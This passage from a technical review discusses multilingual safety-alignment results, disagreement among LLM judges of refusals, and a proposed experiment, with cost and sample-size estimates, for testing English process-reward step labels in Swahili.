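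Safety also improved in languages that were not in the training data. Qwen's rate of unsafe answers fell from 62.9% to 1.3% in Swahili and from 12.7% to 0.6% in Javanese. Gemma improved less, from 8.3% to 3.5% in Swahili and from 10.8% to 8.6% in Javanese.

### A model as its own English teacher

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, use the model's English behaviour directly as supervision. They make two copies of one model, a teacher and a student, and train the student as follows:

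1. The student receives a harmful prompt in, say, Bengali.
2. The teacher receives the same Bengali prompt, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.
3. Either copy writes a response, and both calculate the probability of every possible next token at each point in it.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher does not change.

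The method needs translated prompts but no example responses. Some tokens matter more than others to whether a response is a refusal, so Qin and colleagues weight each position by

w = (1 − H / log K) × (1 − p)

H is the entropy of the teacher's K most likely next tokens, which measures the teacher's uncertainty between them, and p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's most likely token. The weight is high when both H and p are low. For example, if H / log K is 0.1, the weight is 0.72 when p is 0.2 and 0.045 when p is 0.95. The weighting modestly lowers Llama 3 8B's average failure rate on MultiJail, from 3.3% to 2.0%.

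The researchers trained on prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in ten languages. The table shows MultiJail failure rates for languages not in the training data, using the version in which the student writes the responses. A failure is an answer that GPT-4o judged unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant).

| Language | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after |
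|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 22.5% | 1.3% | 14.0% | 1.9% |
| Korean | 17.5% | 1.3% | 13.3% | 2.2% |
| Thai | 10.8% | 1.9% | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| Javanese | 39.4% | 5.1% | 19.7% | 16.8% |
| Swahili | 69.5% | 4.1% | 94.9% | 67.6% |

Llama's results are strong evidence that safe behaviour in English can carry over to languages with no supervision of their own. Qwen's results improve as clearly in Italian, Korean and Thai, but much less in Javanese and Swahili.

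English reasoning is an important part of the method. Llama's average failure rate over the ten languages was 7.0% with only the English prompt, 8.0% with only the instruction to reason in English, and 2.0% with both. Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal instead left the rate at 11.6% and cut Llama's MMMLU accuracy from 48.2% to 18.6%, while the full method did not change that accuracy.

However, the teacher's language does not have to be English. With Chinese as the teacher's language, Qwen3's average failure rate was 11.8%, compared with 10.0% with English and 21.7% before training. The method requires a language in which the model already refuses reliably, and good translations of the prompts. Qin and colleagues also show that training mostly preserves accuracy on MMMLU and MGSM, but neither benchmark measures whether a model refuses harmless requests.

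### Incoherent answers counted as unsafe

Qwen3's failure rate in Swahili is still 67.6% after training, but invalid answers account for 61.0 points of that and unsafe answers for only 6.7. Qin and colleagues report that Qwen3 reasons safely in English on these prompts but can't write a valid Swahili answer. They don't break down the 94.9% failure rate from before training in the same way, so their results don't show how much safer the model became.

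Swahili accounts for two thirds of Qwen3's remaining failures after training across all ten languages. Without Swahili, the average failure rate would be 3.6% instead of 10.0%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the same model on the same Swahili prompts and found 62.9% unsafe answers before training, 32 percentage points below Qin and colleagues' failure rate. In English the two studies differ by only 2 points. Different settings and different treatment of incoherent answers may each explain some of the Swahili gap. Zhang and colleagues define an answer as unsafe if it fulfils the harmful request and safe if the model refuses, with no category for an answer that does neither. Their 1.3% unsafe rate after training could therefore depend on how they classified many incoherent answers, and comparing it with Qin and colleagues' 67.6% would be weak evidence of which method works better.

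Incoherence explains only part of the safety gap. According to Qin and colleagues, it is a major factor only for the Qwen models in Swahili, and unsafe answers make up most of the failures elsewhere. If so, Llama 3's failure rate of 69.5% in Swahili before training reflects a real safety problem.

### Judges that disagree about refusals

Refusal rates can also depend on the judge, even in languages with a lot of text. Aziz and colleagues had two specialised safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, grade the same responses that GPT-4o-mini had graded. These are the refusal rates for Llama 3.1 on harmful prompts.

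| Language | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.7% | 93.0% | 97.2% |
| Hindi | 67.0% | 71.9% | 84.3% |
| Japanese | 57.0% | 65.0% | 95.3% |
| Korean | 50.5% | 57.5% | 95.6% |

Llama's refusal rate is 42 percentage points lower in Korean than in English when GPT-4o-mini classifies the responses, but the two rates differ by less than 2 points when PolyGuard does. The judges may be applying different standards, since GPT-4o-mini is instructed not to count a response as a refusal if it gives any substantive help, even with a warning. Because the judges nearly agree on the English responses, different standards would explain the Korean gap only if Llama combines help with a warning much more often in Korean. Otherwise, at least one judge is misclassifying Korean responses.

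Human graders could settle this, but Aziz and colleagues had people check responses only in the six low-resource languages. People agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 92.5% of the 600 responses they checked, with agreement ranging from 88% in Burmese to 97% in Swahili. GPT-4o-mini labelled 146 responses as refusals and people labelled 127, so GPT-4o-mini slightly overstated how often the models refused.

The gap for low-resource languages also depends less on the choice of judge than the Korean gap does. PolyGuard supports none of the six languages, but Qwen3Guard supports four. In those four, replacing GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3Guard changed each model's average refusal rate for harmful prompts by less than 4 points. However, Qwen3Guard found more refusals of harmless prompts, by 12 points for Qwen2.5. If Qwen3Guard is right, Qwen2.5 distinguishes harmful from harmless requests even less well than GPT-4o-mini's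 figures suggest.

Comparisons between training methods depend more on the choice of judge. On a second set of 500 harmful prompts in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge, Llama 3's failure rate was 1.8% after self-distillation and 6.4% after rDPO, a variant of DPO trained on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the rates were 1.7% and 1.4%, which reverses the order. Self-distillation still made the model much safer according to both judges. Before it, the failure rate was 15.8% with GPT-4o as the judge and 12.2% with GPT-5.5.

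Human checks of these judges used English translations, which can hide broken Swahili or garble a clear refusal. In Qin and colleagues' study, five people graded 1,956 responses from machine translations and agreed with GPT-4o more than 97% of the time. Aziz and colleagues' graders saw the original responses alongside the translations. Native speakers reading the original answers would avoid this problem, and they could count refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers separately.

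## How to test English step labels in another language

Nobody appears to have tested the whole route from an English step label to better reasoning in a language such as Swahili. The experiment below is a proposal for doing so, built from methods that researchers have already used separately. It has three stages:

1. Annotators relabel translated steps, to check whether English labels are still correct in Swahili.
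2. A reward model looks for errors in solutions written in Swahili.
3. Researchers train matched models on English, translated and native labels, and compare the reasoning that results.

Swahili is a good first choice because English labels clearly fell short for it in Wang and colleagues' grade-school results, and it has tens of millions of speakers who could serve as annotators.

### Stage 1: relabelling translated steps

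A mistranslation such as "12 eggs in all" for "12 eggs each" makes the step 3 × 12 = 36 wrong, but its copied label still says it is correct. Even rare damage of this kind adds up over a solution. If translation spoils each label with probability d, independently of the others, the chance that a solution with k steps has at least one bad label is

1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

If translation makes 2% of step labels wrong (d = 2%) and the errors are independent, about 11% of six-step solutions have at least one bad label. The training solutions that Wang and colleagues translated are about that long, averaging 6.2 to 6.4 steps. Solutions in PRM800K's test set average 22 steps, and at that length the same error rate would affect about 36% of solutions. In practice the errors probably cluster, since one mistranslated question can spoil several steps. Fewer solutions would then be affected, but each of those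 would have more bad labels.

To measure how often translation makes an English label wrong, three bilingual annotators would judge whether each of about 1,000 translated steps is correct. They would read the Swahili question and the earlier steps, but not the English text or its label. The sample should exclude steps after the first error, because their correctness is ambiguous.

Hiding the English label matters because people may defer to it. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond to factual errors, native speakers started with labels that a lead annotator had given to English translations. They changed some of these labels. For example, both German annotators rejected "praise" as a label for *bildhafte* ("vivid"). Their labels might have differed more from the lead annotator's if they hadn't seen those first.

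Other annotators should label the English originals in the same way, because some of the English labels are wrong. If annotators reject 10% of the labels in English and 12% in Swahili, translation accounts for about 2 points. With 1,000 steps per language, that difference is uncertain by almost 3 points either way, so a bilingual referee should compare the two texts wherever the Swahili annotators reject a copied label and decide whether translation changed the meaning.

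*XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018) is a precedent. It tests, in 15 languages, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Professional translators produced the sentences, and the researchers copied the labels from the English originals. Bilingual annotators then relabelled 100 examples in English and 100 different ones in French. They recovered the original label for 85% of the English examples and 83% of the French ones, and the researchers concluded that translation had preserved the meaning. But that 2-point difference is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the check could have missed substantial damage.

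Results from other languages vary. *OCNLI* (2020) relabelled XNLI's Chinese examples, and the majority vote of five annotators matched the copied label only 67% of the time. On the paper's own data, which was written in Chinese, the lowest comparable figure was 88%. That check had no English control, so translation may not explain the whole gap. In *Data and Representation for Turkish Natural Language Inference* (2020), which used machine translation, the majority of annotators found 94% to 99% of labels still consistent. Annotators in *PolyMath* (2025) found content errors in 0.8% to 20% of GPT-4o's translations of the hardest math problems, depending on the language. A developer can't infer the Swahili damage rate from any of these figures.

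### Choosing the questions

The later stages need Swahili questions with reliable answers, and existing test sets can mislead. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found faults in both MGSM and its usual grading program. Some human translations changed the question. In one problem, the English question is how many girls are not in the scouts, but the German question is how many are. The grading program also misread numbers, such as "2.000", which can mean two thousand in French but was read as 2.

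They corrected both faults and tested the same models again.

| Model | English, before and after | French, before and after | Swahili, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6%, 99.6% | 80.0%, 98.4% | 95.2%, 98.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.4%, 100% | 86.8%, 98.0% | 86.4%, 91.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.6%, 99.6% | 84.4%, 97.6% | 75.6%, 81.2% |

GPT-5's gap between English and French fell from 17.6 points to 1.2. Fixing only how numbers were read raised GPT-5's French score to 90%. Gemma's Bengali score rose from 45.2% to 91.2%, mostly because the old program could not read Bengali numerals. But gpt-oss-20b still scores 18 points lower in Swahili than in English, so some gaps are real.

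The revision, MGSM-Rev2, changed 15.8% of the questions on average, according to Ki and colleagues. Its method may somewhat inflate language models' scores. Peter and colleagues retranslated a question when most strong models failed it, then checked that models could solve the new version. This process can miss translation errors that don't stop models from answering correctly. One translation had "Thursday" for "Tuesday", and the researchers found the error only by reading the question, because most models had inferred the intended day. Swahili speakers should therefore check every question, including the ones that models answer correctly.

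Models may also have memorised the questions. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. They found that 56% of the dataset-language pairs were translated from English. To test for memorisation, they compared how seven models handled original items and nine paraphrases of each. The test flagged 45.5% of model-language pairs for MGSM and 21.0% for AfriMGSM, its counterpart for African languages.

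The lower figure for AfriMGSM is only weak evidence against memorisation. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and if they are poor in African languages, the test is less able to detect memorisation there. Memorisation would be a serious problem for this experiment, because a model that has memorised the answers can score well without relying on its reasoning, whatever labels its reward model was trained on.

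Templates with changeable numbers avoid most of this. Enevoldsen and colleagues have released theirs in 15 languages, with the code for extending them. Besides the translators' own review and automatic tests, the researchers generated 20 versions of each problem and reviewed every template that Claude Opus 4.8 got wrong. Swahili is not among the 15 languages, but native speakers could add it. Each template would then give matching English and Swahili questions with an answer that a program can check.

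A model may reason in English even when given a good Swahili question. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that models almost always reason in English on translated mathematics tests, and that their mistakes come more from weak mathematics than from weak language skills. Researchers should therefore record the language of every trace and analyse English traces separately.

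### Stage 2: finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench*, with its 3,400 English solutions by twelve language models, provides the format for testing the reward model. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on faulty and correct solutions, shown here for two invented reward models:

| Reward model | Errors found in faulty solutions | Correct solutions accepted | Ordinary average | F1 |
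|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B | 50% | 95% | 0.73 | 0.66 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of a reward model's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on faulty ones, so it stays close to the lower of the two. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) trained a reward model on Math-Shepherd's labels. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, the model accepted 96.7% of the correct solutions but found the error in only 4.0% of the faulty ones, which gave it an F1 of 7.6%. Anyone testing Swahili should report both accuracies as well as F1, since they show whether a reward model tends to miss errors or reject correct solutions.

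The solutions should be written in Swahili from the start. Translated solutions contain the mistakes that models make in English, and native speakers in Anugraha and colleagues' study rated translated reasoning slightly below reasoning written in their language. Getting enough Swahili solutions may require training a model to write them. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) produced a model that reasoned entirely in Japanese on every test. The small model couldn't learn from the strict reward at first, so the researchers began with a more permissive one.

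For ProcessBench, three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same verdict. The researchers discarded the solutions that never got three matching verdicts, which were about 30% of the total. Discarding cases that divide experts probably makes the test easier, so anyone building a Swahili version should report how many solutions they discarded.

Translators would then put the Swahili solutions into English, and the reward model would judge both versions. If it finds an error in the English version but misses it in the original, it has trouble with Swahili. If it misses the error in both, the error may be unlike those in its training data. *XNLIeu* (2024) made a similar comparison possible in Basque, with a machine-translated test set, a corrected version, and a separate set written from scratch in Basque.

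### Stage 3: training on each kind of label

Researchers would train four reward models from the same base model, each on 2,000 solutions with about 12,000 labelled steps in total.

| Solutions | Labels |
|---|---|
| Written in English | English originals |
| The same solutions in Swahili translation | Copied from English |
| The same translations | Corrected by Swahili speakers |
| Written in Swahili | Assigned by Swahili speakers |

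Comparing copied with corrected labels isolates the effect of label damage, because the text is identical. Comparing corrected translations with native solutions shows the value of natural Swahili and of mistakes that models make in Swahili. All the sets should have problems of similar difficulty and the same share of faulty solutions. They should also treat PRM800K's neutral labels the same way. ProcessBench counted them as correct when training its own reward model.

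A fifth reward model should be trained on all the available English labels, since a developer would not discard most of them. If the model trained on native labels does better than the one trained on an equal number of English labels but worse than this fifth model, native labels are more useful per label, but 2,000 solutions are too few to match the full English set.

Each reward model would then select among Swahili solutions and train a copy of the same language model by reinforcement learning. Another copy would receive rewards only for right final answers. Researchers would measure three things in the trained models:

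- the share of right answers to new Swahili questions
- the share of solutions in which native speakers, not knowing which model wrote them, find no wrong step
- how often changing an early step changes the final answer, as in the perturbation tests of faithfulness

If accuracy rises but the steps are no better than those from a model trained with final-answer rewards, the step labels have only rewarded right answers, at a higher cost than final-answer rewards. If the steps improve but changing them rarely affects the answer, a user can learn more mathematics from them but can't be confident that the model reasoned that way.

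### Reading the results

Several faults can produce the same low score, so each needs its own comparison.

| Result | Most likely problem |
|---|---|
| Annotators reject more labels in Swahili than in English, and correcting them improves the reward model | Translation |
| The reward model finds the errors only when it gets the question in English, with the solution still in Swahili | Misunderstanding the question |
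| It still misses the errors with an English question, and changing the threshold doesn't help | Judging the steps |
| It finds fewer errors but accepts more correct solutions, and a new threshold restores F1 | Score level |

A reward model can perform worse in another language because its scores have shifted, even if it still distinguishes good steps from bad ones. Suppose a model finds 80% of errors and accepts 90% of correct solutions in English, but 50% and 95% in Swahili. It may be giving every Swahili step a higher score, so that fewer fall below the threshold for an error. Researchers can test this by choosing a new threshold on a separate set of Swahili solutions. If F1, the harmonic mean of the two percentages, returns to the English level of about 0.85, the model could already distinguish good Swahili steps from bad ones.

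The trained language models' errors need a similar diagnosis. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) represents each solution as a graph of its calculations and compares the graph with an English reference. In the egg problem, 36 + 5 = 41 would suggest that the model misread "break", while 36 − 5 = 29 is an arithmetic mistake. A correct solution that uses a different method would also differ from the reference, so a person should check the mismatches.

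### How many questions are enough

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy s measured on n independent questions as

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

At 80% accuracy on 250 questions, the number MGSM has in each language, the standard error is 2.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 5 points either way.

Comparing two models takes more questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

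n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing 80% from 75% would take about 1,090 questions per group, or 2,180 in all. In Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, step rewards beat outcome rewards in Swahili by six questions out of 250. Detecting a difference that small would take about 6,500 questions per group.

Giving both models the same questions saves most of this work. Suppose both models solve 70% of the questions, the better one alone solves another 10%, and the weaker one alone another 5%. Their accuracies are still 80% and 75%, but about 460 questions are enough, because the questions on which they agree no longer add noise. The saving depends on how often the models agree. Miller says that pairing cuts the variance by a third when the correlation between two models' scores is 0.5, but his own formula gives a half.

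Sampling several answers to each question also helps, and answers are much cheaper than new Swahili questions. In another of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly, sampling four answers per question halves the variance, but sampling more can never cut it by more than two thirds in total.

Translations of one question aren't independent questions. MGSM has 2,500 items across ten languages, but Miller found that the true standard error was 1.88 times the one calculated as if the items were independent, so they are equivalent to only about 700 independent items. Steps from one solution are also related, so researchers should calculate uncertainty from whole solutions rather than individual steps. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) groups paraphrases of one question in the same way, and cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical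 evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles related items and paired comparisons of models, and adjusts for multiple comparisons.

For stage 2, 300 faulty and 300 correct solutions would be a reasonable minimum. With that many, the margin of error would be 4.5 points for an 80% accuracy on the faulty solutions and 3.4 points for a 90% accuracy on the correct ones.

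More questions can't remove the chance variation between training runs, which may be the hardest problem in stage 3. If the Swahili runs varied as much as Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek ones, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 12 runs for each kind of label. Best-of-N selection would be a better first comparison because it needs no reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained their reward models on four GPUs, so repeating that training wouldn't take much hardware.

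### What the labels would cost

Prices for this work are hard to find, and only 17 of the 51 benchmarks in Uppadhyay and colleagues' audit disclose what annotators earned. *Towards Fine-Grained Information* (2023) paid annotators about $0.80 per segment to locate omissions in translations. The annotators had to score at least 95% on a 100-example exam, and another professional relabelled a tenth of the data without seeing the first labels. Checking a mathematical step probably takes longer, so $0.80 per step is a low estimate.

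| Work | Step judgments | Cost at $0.80 each |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: 1,000 steps, two languages, three annotators | 6,000 | $4,800 |
| Stage 2: 600 usable solutions, including discarded ones | about 19,000 | about $15,500 |
| Stage 3: corrected and native training labels | 24,000 | $19,200 |

The stage 2 estimate assumes six steps per solution, the agreement rates from the grade-school part of ProcessBench, and ProcessBench's overall discard rate of 30%. The total is about $40,000, excluding translation, the bilingual referee, and the human ratings of the trained models. If stage 1 shows almost no damage, the researchers can skip the corrected labels and save $9,600.

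Grade-school problems also cost less to annotate because annotators don't need advanced mathematics. Even ProcessBench's experts hesitated over olympiad problems until the researchers gave them reference solutions.

### When checking answers is enough

A program can check a final answer in any language with almost no effort, provided it reads the numbers correctly. That check is enough only if solutions with correct answers rarely contain wrong steps. In ProcessBench, wrong steps appeared in 3.5% of correct-answer solutions to grade-school problems, 18.8% of those to MATH problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% of those to problems from two olympiad-level collections.

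For simple word problems, final answers are probably good enough for choosing solutions and for most reinforcement learning. These figures come from English solutions by older models, so researchers should first check how often the reasoning is wrong in about 200 Swahili solutions with right answers. Harder problems still need step labels, as does any product that shows students where they went wrong.

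Programs can also produce step labels for some kinds of problem. Pisano and Navigli generated nearly a million labelled steps from planning puzzles, such as moving blocks into a given order. A planning program checked whether each move was possible and whether it belonged to a shortest solution, and templates turned the moves into English. Adding these steps to Math-Shepherd's data raised a reward model's average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4% to 44.0%, but adding them to PRM800K raised it only from 60.6% to 62.9%. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise builds matching correct and faulty chains in symbols before putting them into words. A Swahili speaker could translate the planning templates once, and the labels would stay correct as long as the translations were accurate. The sentences would be stiff, so this data would work best alongside naturally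 written solutions.

Some methods need no human step labels for training. The reward model in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* is better at finding the first error in a solution than a prompted judge built on the same language model. But in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the best overall result on ProcessBench came from a model with large-scale step supervision. A developer with little money should therefore pay for the 600 human-checked solutions in stage 2 before buying any Swahili training labels, because without those solutions the developer can't directly tell whether cheaper labels work.
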